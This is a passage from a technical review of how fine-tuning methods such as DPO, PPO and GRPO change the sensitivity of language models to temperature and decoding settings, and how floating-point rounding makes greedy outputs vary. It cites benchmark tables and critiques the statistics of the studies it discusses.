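| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

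The 70B pair is the best evidence here that fine-tuning reduces decoding sensitivity. Both models scored about 78% at the first setting, but at the last setting the base model scored 14.5 points lower and the Instruct model only 2.6 points lower.

The 8B pair is less convincing. Yang and colleagues say fine-tuned models typically lose under 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 19.8%, slightly more than the 70B base model. The 8B Instruct model lost 12.5 points and the 8B base model lost 17. This gap looks larger in relative terms because the Instruct model started from a higher score.

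The distilled model lost less than the other 8B models, but it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses and had no reinforcement learning of its own. A model trained with SFT on long reasoning can therefore have low sensitivity to decoding settings. The Instruct models went through both SFT and preference training, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

The scores of fine-tuned models also varied less when Yang and colleagues repeated the test at a single setting (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9). With one reply per question, the standard deviation was 27.8 points for the 70B base model and 16.4 for its Instruct version. These must be deviations for individual questions, because the standard deviation of a total score over 200 questions could be at most about 3.5 points across independent runs. Since the two models were about equally accurate, the Instruct model must vary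 less because there are more questions that it almost always or almost never answers correctly.

For the 8B pair, higher accuracy may partly explain the smaller deviation, which fell from 36.4 to 31.5 points while accuracy rose from 54% to 63%. The branching factor, which Yang and colleagues call a strong predictor of these deviations, predicts them only among models of similar size. The 8B and 70B distilled models both had a branching factor of 1.23, but their deviations were 27.1 and 14.3 points.

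Another of their experiments is hard to interpret. They cut off the distilled 8B model's replies at the 25th or 200th token, sampled new endings, and found much lower accuracy. They take this as a sign that the model had committed to one line of reasoning. But the model's own opening plus a new ending sampled at the same settings is an ordinary reply, so average accuracy should not change. Something else in the procedure, perhaps the choice of openings, probably lowered the scores.

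In an earlier study, *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of decoding methods. They tested Llama-2-7B and its Chat version with eight deterministic methods and six that sample at random. They tuned each method separately for each task, so their figures show how much the choice of method matters when the settings are already good. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the base model scored between 7.8% and 21.2% depending on the method, and the Chat model scored between 16.0% and 21.6%.

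A model whose scores vary less across decoding methods can still score lower. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the Chat model scored between 50.6% and 53.6% across decoding methods, while the base model ranged from 46.1% to 64.4%. With greedy decoding, the base model scored 62.9%, which is 9.3 points above the Chat model's best score.

Shi and colleagues found no such narrowing on two summarization tasks, mostly because of one decoding method, DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers of the network. With DoLa, the Chat model often failed to end its replies. On one of the tasks, it scored 8.8 with DoLa and between 15.8 and 17.0 with the other 13 methods, a much narrower range than the base model's 20.2 to 27.9.

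They attribute the narrowing partly to more concentrated probabilities, since the Chat model's token entropy on GSM8K was about a quarter of the base model's. They also note that the Chat model repeated itself less under greedy decoding and wrote in a more structured style. Either change could make scores steadier even if the probabilities were no more concentrated.

### DPO and PPO at different temperatures

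Rafailov and colleagues trained the same SFT model with DPO and with PPO, then had both resulting models summarize Reddit posts at temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At temperature 0, the DPO model won about 61% of comparisons and the PPO model 57%. As the temperature rose, the DPO model's win rate fell much less than the PPO model's, which could drop to the level of a base model with no fine-tuning.

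Human raters noticed the difference too, preferring the PPO model's summaries at temperature 1 to its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. PPO training therefore does not guarantee low sensitivity to decoding settings.

Later results don't show a consistent difference between DPO and PPO. *TUR-DPO* (2026) tested dialogue models at temperatures from 0.3 to 0.9, and both methods did best at 0.5. From 0.5 to 0.9, DPO's win rate fell from 65.5% to 61.2% and PPO's from 68.5% to 64.0%, almost the same drop. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate rose at lower temperatures while PPO's fell, and suggests that this is because PPO was trained at temperature 1. However, those win rates come from comparing the trained models with each other, so PPO's could have fallen just because the other models improved.

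These experiments compare DPO with PPO, but their published figures don't show whether either method made the SFT model it started from more or less sensitive to temperature.

### Before and after GRPO

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) directly tested how GRPO affects sensitivity to temperature. They trained three Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on MATH problems. During training, the models wrote eight responses per problem at temperature 1, and the KL penalty was very small (β = 0.001). Before and after training, Qin and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each of 500 test problems at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and calculated the share of correct replies to each problem.

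Before GRPO, temperature had a large effect on the 1.5B model. Higher temperatures lowered its success rates on easy problems and slightly raised them on harder ones. After GRPO, the success rates were about the same at every temperature tested. Qin and colleagues call this temperature distillation, and found it at other model sizes, on other benchmarks and in another model family. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the change comes from the GRPO stage alone.

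Qin and colleagues found that GRPO did not significantly raise coverage, the number of problems with at least one correct reply in 64, when they sampled each model at the temperature that suited it best.

They attribute the steadier success rates to fewer mistakes in carrying out a solution. They had another model grade separately whether each reply had a valid plan and whether it followed the plan correctly. Even the smallest model usually had a valid plan. GRPO mainly improved the execution, by reducing basic mistakes in math and logic. Before training, the 1.5B model's chance of answering one problem correctly depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block", a choice that was irrelevant to the solution.

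A model that makes fewer mistakes can be less sensitive to temperature, even if raising the temperature multiplies its mistakes by as much as before. Suppose a solution requires ten correct steps, and a higher temperature raises the chance of a mistake at each step from 1% to 5%. The success rate falls from 90% to 60%. If training cuts both error rates to a tenth, the same fivefold increase, from 0.1% to 0.5%, lowers the success rate only from 99% to 95%.

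Qin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small network trained from scratch to solve an artificial puzzle. GRPO raised its success rate mostly at temperatures above 0.5, where the network had been making the most errors.

Matching curves show that the overall pattern of success rates is stable across temperatures, but not that each problem's rate is. Each curve ranks the problems separately at its own temperature, from the highest success rate to the lowest. If a model solved problem A 90% of the time and problem B 10% of the time at one temperature, and the reverse at another, the two curves would be identical.

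The tests also used temperatures close to the one used in training. GRPO trains the model to do well when sampled at that temperature, so good results at 1 and below are unsurprising. Training at a higher temperature should extend the range over which the model does well. If a model learns to favour a good token over a bad one by 100 to 1 while sampling at temperature 2, its odds at temperature 1 are 10,000 to 1.

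Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found that coding models could train stably at higher temperatures as GRPO-style training went on, and Qwen3 models remained stable at a training temperature of 1.8. Over the same period, variety in wording at any fixed temperature fell. Runs at different temperatures also ended up with similar variety, as one would expect if the models adjust their probabilities to offset the temperature. These results concern sampling during training, not a finished model's scores at different settings.

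In mathematics, Yue and colleagues likewise found that their base model got worse above temperature 1 while the trained model stayed relatively steady.

Lower sensitivity is a drawback for someone who raises the temperature to get more varied attempts. Tan and colleagues measured pass@k for up to 16 attempts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Higher temperatures improved pass@k for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, QwQ-32B and a distilled Llama model, but made little difference or slightly lowered it for MiMo-7B-RL and the Qwen3 Thinking models.

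Tan and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the finished models they compared also differ in other ways. QwQ-32B was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it still benefited from higher temperatures. Some models also had little room to improve. For example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 97% of GSM8K problems and 99% of a set of MATH problems within 16 attempts at temperature 0.6.

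### When temperature 0 is the harmful setting

Lowering the temperature can also hurt a model, and further training can reduce that damage. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, started from a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it with PPO on just eight MATH problems. They preferred PPO to GRPO for this because GRPO's reward signal disappears once every response in a group is correct. They then compared one greedy reply per question with the average of four replies at temperature 0.6:

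| | MATH-500, T = 0 | MATH-500, T = 0.6 | AIME 2024, T = 0 | AIME 2024, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 70% | 84.3% | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| After PPO | 81% | 81% | 23.3% | 30% |

On MATH-500, a 14-point gap between greedy decoding and temperature 0.6 disappeared after training. The model's score rose sharply under greedy decoding but fell by about three points at temperature 0.6, so the gap closed partly because the model got worse at the setting where it had done best. The AIME results also suggest lower sensitivity, but they are much weaker evidence because the test has only 30 problems and the greedy score rose from four correct answers to seven.

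Shorter replies may explain part of the improvement. At temperature 0.6, the average MATH-500 reply shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965. Fatemi and colleagues note that reasoning models often fail by repeating themselves endlessly. Greedy decoding can make this worse because no random token breaks the loop. A model that finishes sooner has less time to start looping. The experiment covers only two temperatures, so it can't show what happens between them or above 0.6.

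### What a flat average can hide

Temperature has little effect on many recent models in ordinary tests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 for four of them, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 knowledge questions. The share of questions on which a model recalled everything required changed by at most 0.46 points. The paper didn't compare these models with earlier versions of the same models, so the result doesn't show which stage of training made them so steady.

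Average accuracy can stay the same across temperatures while results on individual questions change. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested four Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with 1,024 replies per question at every setting above zero. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was nearly identical across temperatures on five benchmarks, but some hard questions had a few correct replies at one temperature and none at another.

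At temperature 0.6, Qwen3-4B solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once. The figure rose to 73.3% when a problem counted as solved if any temperature produced a correct reply. The combined figure uses about 12 times as many replies, so some increase would be likely even if temperature made no difference. To check this, the researchers drew 13,312 replies at a single temperature. This produced some more correct answers, but a model that reviewed the reasoning rejected them as lucky guesses.

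The evidence from single questions is weaker. On one AIME problem, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. This difference could be due to chance, because if the true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, the model would still fail all 1,024 attempts about 14% of the time.

Fully trained models can also show modest differences of this kind. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a Qwen3-4B model after reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 58.3% at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The largest gap is about four problems. That would matter little to someone reading one reply, but it could matter to someone searching many attempts for a rare solution.

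## When does training make outputs more variable?

Fine-tuning can make outputs more variable, most clearly when it teaches a model to do something it almost never did before. A model that fails a task on every run is consistent, but once it has partly learned the task, it succeeds on some runs and fails on others. Fine-tuned models can also break down at high temperatures, some at much lower temperatures than others made from the same base model. It is harder to show that PPO, DPO or GRPO is the cause, because the models usually also differ in their training data.

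In Olmo 3, DPO made the Instruct model's GSM8K answers more varied. Reinforcement learning can raise token entropy while final answers converge, and DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody rated. These are increases at fixed decoding settings, so they don't show that a model has become more sensitive to those settings. Testing that requires running the same model before and after training at two or more settings.

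### One SFT model at two temperatures

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started from a LLaMA 7B model that had undergone SFT on general instructions, trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, and ran all three models at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. They measured variety by sampling 16 replies per prompt, and quality by having Llama-3.1-70B judge whether each reply was at least as good as a reference reply.

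Some test sets contained harmful requests. For these, the judge also rated what the study calls proactivity, which means explaining the harm or offering a safe alternative instead of just refusing. The table shows how the scores changed when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1:

| | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety, average of four test sets | 0.18 → 0.53 | 0.20 → 0.52 | 0.18 → 0.52 |
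| Factuality, AlpacaFarm | 76.1% → 74.0% | 77.9% → 76.5% | 76.2% → 77.6% |
| Factuality, AlpacaEval | 62.0% → 60.5% | 63.4% → 66.2% | 58.9% → 58.9% |
| Proactivity, PKU-SafeRLHF | 50.7% → 53.9% | 90.0% → 94.0% | 56.9% → 67.2% |
| Proactivity, BeaverTails | 9.8% → 9.9% | 55.8% → 63.2% | 42.8% → 46.1% |
| Proactivity, DataAdvisor | 0.3% → 0.5% | 55.7% → 74.7% | 22.1% → 32.8% |

Variety is the average of a wording score and a meaning score. On one test set, Reddit summaries, the published values at temperature 1 are one minus that average for every method. This appears to be an error, so the variety row in the table uses the average itself.

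Variety rose by about the same amount in all three models. At temperature 0.1, the DPO model's replies were slightly more varied than the SFT model's. The difference was entirely in wording and may be related to length, since the DPO model tended to write longer replies.

Temperature barely affected factuality in any of the models. The largest change in the table, 2.8 points for DPO on AlpacaEval, could easily be chance, because a score of about 63% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.7 points. Janiak and colleagues suggest that factuality stayed stable because preference training makes models overconfident, which reduces the effect of temperature. But the SFT model's factuality was about as stable without preference training, so this explanation seems unnecessary.

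Proactivity, by contrast, was clearly more sensitive to temperature in the PPO and DPO models than in the SFT model they started from. At the higher temperature, the SFT model's score on DataAdvisor improved by 0.2 points, PPO's by 10.7 and DPO's by 19. The test set has 1,000 prompts, so chance can't explain the larger changes. One possible reason for them is that a trained model's most likely refusal is a short one, which it produces more often at low temperatures.

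The increase can't be attributed to DPO or PPO alone, because the SFT model was trained only on general instructions, while the DPO and PPO training data also included safety examples. An SFT model also trained on good replies to harmful requests might have been just as sensitive to temperature. The study reports confidence intervals for the judge's ratings but doesn't test whether the effect of temperature differs between methods.

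Temperature hardly changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model gave a harmful answer to 91% of requests at both settings, and the DPO model did so for 2% to 3%. The two models were about equally stable, even though the SFT model was far less safe. The PPO model's rate rose from 0.4% to 2%, a fivefold increase but a small one in absolute terms.

PPO's rate of false refusals (declining harmless requests) on AlpacaEval seems to rise from 0.9% to 5.2%. This would be a more worrying kind of sensitivity, but the low-temperature figure may be wrong because other PPO entries in the same table contradict Janiak and colleagues' main results.

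### Same base model, different breaking points

The largest drops in accuracy come from *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, which tested 13 instruction-tuned models at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 without truncation. Each model answered 50 questions three times from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Replies could be at most 1,024 tokens long. Five of the models show the range:

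| | Accuracy at 0.7 | At 1 | At 1.3 | Replies that hit the length limit, 0.7 → 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% | 11% → 86% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 47% | 36% | 27% | 0% → 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39% | 41% | 22% | 47% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 66% | 58% | 2% → 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 61% | 65% | 10% → 12% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B come from the same base model, but Meta fine-tuned the first and Nous Research the second. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Llama's accuracy fell by 38 points (95% confidence interval 28 to 48) and Hermes's by 19 (10 to 29). They started within two points of each other, so starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Nearly all of the difference arose above temperature 1. Between 0.7 and 1, each model lost about ten points, although in a rerun Hermes lost nothing in that range.

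Since the base model is the same, the gap has to come from what the developers did afterwards. Reinforcement learning or preference training may not have caused it, because the two recipes also differ in their example responses and the study tested no checkpoints from between the stages. The study didn't test the base model either, so Llama's fine-tuning could have made the model more fragile, or Hermes's could have made it less so. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that Llama's fine-tuning helped at lower temperatures, because the Instruct version lost fewer points than the base model between 0.6 and 1.

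Grover (2026), whose work *Temperature Fragility* discusses, instead concluded that instruction tuning is the main factor that makes models robust to temperature. But the most robust models in that experiment scored only 11% to 30% on its artificial tasks, so they had little accuracy to lose. All six fragile models in *Temperature Fragility* were also instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning does not guarantee robustness to temperature.

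Measuring stability at a single sampling setting can be misleading. Karouzos and colleagues found that, at temperature 0.6 with truncation, replies from the finished OLMo-3-7B Instruct model varied in meaning only about a third as much as its base model's. At temperature 1.3 without truncation, the same model lost 17 points of accuracy.

#### What the lost accuracy looks like

The fragile models lost accuracy mostly because they stopped producing answers, and rarely because they chose wrong ones. A typical failed reply from Llama-3.1-8B set out the problem sensibly, lost coherence partway through, and continued as unrelated words until it reached the length limit. A second model, which was not given the temperature, labeled a sample of replies. It classified all eight of Llama's cut-off replies at temperature 1.3 as degenerate and all eight at 0.7 as coherent reasoning that had reached the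 length limit.

At temperature 1.3, the Llama replies that finished in the requested format were 79% accurate, the same as under greedy decoding on the same questions. This suggests that the higher temperature did little harm to the reasoning in replies that stayed coherent, but the comparison covers only 19 replies, which may have come from easier questions.

Removing improbable tokens restored most of the accuracy. At temperature 1.3, averaged over several levels of numerical precision, Llama scored 7% without truncation and 16% with top-p at 0.95. It scored 40% with min-p, which keeps tokens at least 5% as likely as the most likely one, and 49% with top-nσ, which keeps tokens with logits close to the highest. The top-nσ score is about the same as the score at temperature 0.7.

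Top-p did much better, at 38%, when the software applied it before the temperature instead of after. Raising the temperature first gives improbable tokens more of the total probability, so more of them fit within the 95% that top-p keeps. Two systems set to "temperature 1.3, top-p 0.95" can therefore behave very differently.

The models that seemed robust also collapsed at higher temperatures. Compared with its GSM8K score at temperature 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points at 1.3, 24 at 1.5 and 70 at 1.7. Gemma-3-12B lost 3, 15 and 43 points at the same temperatures. Fine-tuning may therefore affect the temperature at which a model breaks down more than whether it does. If so, the same training could appear to raise or lower sensitivity, depending on the highest temperature a study tested.

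### Medical models, opinion scores and rephrased prompts

*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) reports a statistically significant link between specialized training and how much a model's scores depend on the decoding method. The researchers ran general and medical models with 11 decoding methods on five tasks, such as translating medical texts and answering medical questions, with 100 examples per task. They scored replies with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference text. On the question-answering task, the medical model MedAlpaca scored between 0.30 and 0.42 depending on the decoding method.

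Presacan and colleagues conclude that medical models are more sensitive to the choice of method, with p = 0.0004 on one test and p = 0.013 on a more robust version. They suggest that training on a small, specialized dataset leaves a model poorly calibrated, with flatter probabilities on unfamiliar questions.

The tests are weaker support than these p-values suggest. They used 18 data points, one for each combination of model and task, and only five came from medical models. Both tests check whether one group's values are more scattered than the other's, not whether they are higher on average. If the values were sensitivities, medical models could differ more from one another without being more sensitive overall. The study also didn't compare medical models with the same models before medical training, or isolate the effects of PPO, DPO or GRPO.

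Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) argue in *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* that RLHF can make outputs less predictable. In one example, they asked GPT-4o 100 times to rate how positive a restaurant review was, from 0 to 1. The ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 at both temperature 1 and temperature 0. The most common rating, 0.4, made up 63% of replies at temperature 1 and 71% at temperature 0.

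This shows that a fine-tuned commercial model can still give different answers to the same question. Without an earlier version for comparison, we can't tell whether training made the model less consistent. Part of the concern is that a model's judgments may change when its developer updates it, which is a different problem from disagreement between runs of one version.

Sensitivity to rephrased prompts is another kind of variability. In *POSIX* (2024), Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much the probability of a response changed when they replaced the prompt with another with the same intent. Instruction tuning did not necessarily reduce this sensitivity, but adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always did.

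### When success starts near zero

The SFT model in Janiak and colleagues' study was proactive on 0.3% of DataAdvisor requests. A score that low can barely fall, and a modest improvement in the odds of success hardly raises it. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 0.3% to only 0.6% and a rate of 95% to only 97%, but it raises a rate of 50% to 67%.

When a change in decoding settings slightly shifts the log-odds of success, the success rate p changes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is also the run-to-run variance of a right-or-wrong score. As training improves a model, its sensitivity to decoding settings and its run-to-run variance should therefore both rise until it succeeds about half the time, then fall.

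To see how much of the proactivity result this explains, the changes can be converted into odds. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a proactive reply were at temperature 1 than at 0.1:

| | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataAdvisor | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| BeaverTails | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

On DataAdvisor, the odds of a proactive reply rose by the same factor for SFT and PPO, although PPO's score rose by 10.7 points and SFT's by only 0.2. SFT's low starting point could therefore explain the whole difference between the two gains. However, the SFT factor is very uncertain because it is based on about three proactive replies per thousand at one temperature and five at the other.

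PKU-SafeRLHF is a better test, because the SFT model was already proactive about half the time. The PPO model started only six points higher, yet its score rose three times as much. With nearly 2,500 prompts, the difference is probably not due to chance. The starting point can't explain it, so the training or the safety data must have made proactivity more sensitive to temperature.

DPO's average of 56% on DataAdvisor at the low temperature could come from a model that always succeeds on the same 56% of prompts, so the average alone doesn't show that results on individual prompts vary. But if raising the temperature lifts the average by 19 points, the results on many prompts must depend on sampling.

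A low starting score can also make a model look robust. In *Temperature Fragility*, Mistral-7B lost only nine points on MMLU-Pro between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, which put it in the robust group. But it started at 29%, so it lost about a third of its correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B started at 65% and lost seven points, or about a ninth of its correct answers.

### Training at only one decoding setting

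PPO and GRPO usually sample their training replies at a single temperature. If the software also applies top-p at 0.95, the least likely tokens never appear in those replies, so the model gets no direct feedback on choosing those tokens or on what it writes after them. Sampling later at a higher temperature, or without top-p, may therefore produce text that training never corrected.

This explanation fits the collapse at temperature 1.3, since improbable tokens caused it and truncation largely prevented it. But base models also estimate the probabilities of such tokens unreliably, so the collapse could be left over from pretraining. Several fine-tuned models also stayed accurate at 1.3, which a simple version of the explanation would not predict unless their developers trained them at high temperatures.

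If the training setting mattered most, a model should do best near that setting and worse on either side. The dialogue results in *TUR-DPO* offer a limited check. They include DPO, PPO and the paper's own method, a variant of DPO that rewards well-structured reasoning and gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. Their win rates were:

| Temperature | DPO | PPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64.9% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
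| 0.5 | 65.5% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 63.8% | 66.9% | 66.8% |
| 0.9 | 61.2% | 64.0% | 65.1% |

DPO, TUR-DPO and PPO all did best at a temperature of 0.5. This may be because a moderate temperature suits this kind of dialogue, whatever the training method. DPO and TUR-DPO learned from a fixed collection of human-labeled replies, while PPO learned from fresh replies of its own. It therefore seems less likely that each method did best at the temperature that produced its training replies, since these different sources would have to share one temperature.

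*TUR-DPO* generated the candidate replies for its mathematics and question-answering data at a single setting (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95). Those tasks would have been a better test, but the published temperature comparison covers only dialogue and leaves out the SFT model.

The smaller fall for TUR-DPO, 2.8 points, suggests that changing the training objective could reduce sensitivity. The evidence is weak because the paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures and each win rate has a standard error of about one point. A stronger experiment would train copies of one SFT model at several sampling temperatures and test each copy at all of those temperatures.

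### Longer replies give more chances to go wrong

Suppose that every token has a 0.01% chance of being a fatal slip, one from which the reply never recovers. A reply of 500 tokens then has a 95% chance of avoiding such slips, but a reply of 10,000 tokens has only a 37% chance. If a higher temperature makes slips five times as common, the longer reply suffers far more:

| Chance of a fatal slip per token | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
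|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.05% | 78% | 0.7% |

If training makes replies 20 times as long, errors that ruin a reply must become 20 times rarer per token for the same share of replies to avoid them. DAPO-32B's replies, for example, became 3.5 times as long during training. If these errors had become only half as common per token, more of its replies would have gone wrong.

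The results in *Temperature Fragility* partly fit this account. The models' reasoning was typically 212 tokens long on GSM8K and 398 on MMLU-Pro, and the two models that lost the most on GSM8K were cut off more often on the longer task. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of GSM8K replies that hit the length limit rose from 9% at temperature 0.7 to 51% at 1.3, which implies a slip rate of about 0.3% per token. At that rate, 72% of the longer MMLU-Pro replies would hit the limit, but 86% did.

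For Hermes-3-8B, the prediction is 16% but the actual figure is 38%, so length is only part of the reason. Slips may be more common on harder questions, or late in a reply, when earlier odd words have made the text less predictable. The paper also cites Troshin and colleagues (2025), who traced losses in mathematics at high temperatures to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. If the same is true here, the number of critical positions matters more than the number of tokens.

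Qwen3-8B's long "thinking" can be switched on or off, so the effect of longer reasoning can be tested without changing the training. When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 3 points with thinking off and 10 points with thinking on. Its GSM8K score didn't fall in either mode. The thinking test used only 25 questions per task, and the 10-point drop has a confidence interval of 2 to 20, so this is only suggestive evidence that longer reasoning makes the same model more sensitive to temperature.

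Reasoning models can also detect and correct a mistake before it ruins the reply. Training that teaches a model to check its work might therefore make replies both longer and more robust. A moderate increase in length doesn't always matter, either. Janiak and colleagues' DPO model tended to write longer replies than the SFT model, but temperature didn't affect its factuality any more clearly. Training can also shorten replies, as PPO did in Fatemi and colleagues' experiment.

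## How much of the disagreement comes from measurement?

Measurement noise can explain many of the small score differences between models, decoding settings and training methods, but not the largest changes in output variety. A score can shift because of hardware rounding, random sampling, the choice of test questions, or the training seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Repeating a test reduces only some of these errors.

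### Why greedy decoding isn't always repeatable

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

A graphics processor splits a long sum into blocks and works on them in parallel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that the split depends on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a model's logits.

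Tiny changes in token probabilities usually make no difference to the output. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one greedy run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

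*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often such flips happen in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. It compared the model's most likely next token at 32,640 positions when each text was processed alone and in a batch of 32. The token changed at 320 positions in BF16, a widely used 16-bit number format, and at 45 in FP16, which keeps more digits. It never changed in FP32, a 32-bit format. Rerunning the texts alone also changed nothing, so the flips came from the batch size, not randomness in the model.

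A test can miss the effect of batch size, depending on the text lengths and batch sizes it uses. Batch size had no effect on the instruction-tuned version of this model with texts of 512 tokens, but it did with texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 and 16. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Qwen3-8B's greedy reply to one prompt changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128.

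The number format can change a model's replies even when the hardware stays the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and Zhou, 2026) found that greedy replies in BF16 and FP16 differed on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test.

*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes expressing this hidden variation as the temperature at which a stable reference model varies as much as the tested system does at a nominal temperature of zero. The equivalence is approximate, because rounding only swaps tokens that are almost tied, while a higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more probable. Because of this hidden variation, a study of decoding sensitivity may have no true zero-temperature baseline.

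### Rounding errors in long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware setups, which combined two types of processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation between setups in BF16:

| Model | AIME 2024 score | MATH-500 score | Length of AIME replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
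| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 |

In FP32, the AIME deviations fell to zero for all four models. Rounding therefore caused the differences between runs with the same model, prompt and decoding settings.

With only 30 AIME questions, a standard deviation of 9.15 points is about the largest that independent runs could produce, and it would require the model to have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. This estimate is rough because it comes from only twelve setups, so the true deviation may well be lower. Still, one greedy run on AIME can be about as uncertain as one sampled run. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, the reasoning models' scores varied only slightly more than the other models' scores, because changes on individual questions mostly cancelled out.

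These measurements don't separate the effect of training from the effect of length. The two reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the two Instruct models only 2,048. The reasoning models were also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rather than with reinforcement learning, and the study doesn't compare any model before and after training. The Instruct models probably also solved fewer AIME problems, which leaves less room for their scores to vary.

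Reply length alone can have a large effect on the share of replies that differ. After Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned their small model on GSM8K with SFT, batching changed its token at about 0.65% of positions. Its replies averaged 119 tokens, so if these changes are independent, 54% of replies should contain at least one. The measured share was 53.8%. At the same rate per token, nearly every reply of 1,000 tokens would differ.

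In a separate test of the same small model family, SFT on text from the test domain reduced flips by 22%, probably because it made the model more confident and near-ties rarer. PPO, DPO and GRPO could have a similar effect per token, but the study didn't test them. A fair comparison has to match reply lengths or report flips per token. Otherwise, a model could seem more repeatable just because it writes shorter replies.

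Rounding also affects sampled replies, though differently. At temperature 0.7 in FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got exactly the same average AIME score in every setup Yuan and colleagues tried, which is very unlikely unless each setup reused the same random draws. In BF16, the four models' averages over 16 runs varied between setups by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Yuan and colleagues treat this as variance in addition to that from ordinary sampling, but fresh random draws alone could produce variation of up to 2.3 points. The simpler explanation is that rounding replaces one random sample with another. Rounding can therefore change replies even when the seed is fixed, but it needn't add variation when the draws are fresh.

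Fatemi and colleagues' distilled 1.5B model gained 10 points on AIME under greedy decoding after PPO. A difference that large between single runs would not be unusual if the model's score varied between setups as much as those of the two larger distilled models. Its 11-point greedy gain on MATH-500 is much too large for rounding to explain.

### How often does a single run reverse a ranking?

In ReasonBENCH, Potatmitis and colleagues compared 10 prompting strategies on one model, and 12 models with one prompting method, on six tasks. They ran each one 30 times to get a distribution of scores instead of a single result. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the top strategy had a 77% win rate over its nearest rival. The top model beat its nearest rival in 88% of paired runs on the same task, so someone who ran each model once would fail to identify the better one up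 to 12% of the time.

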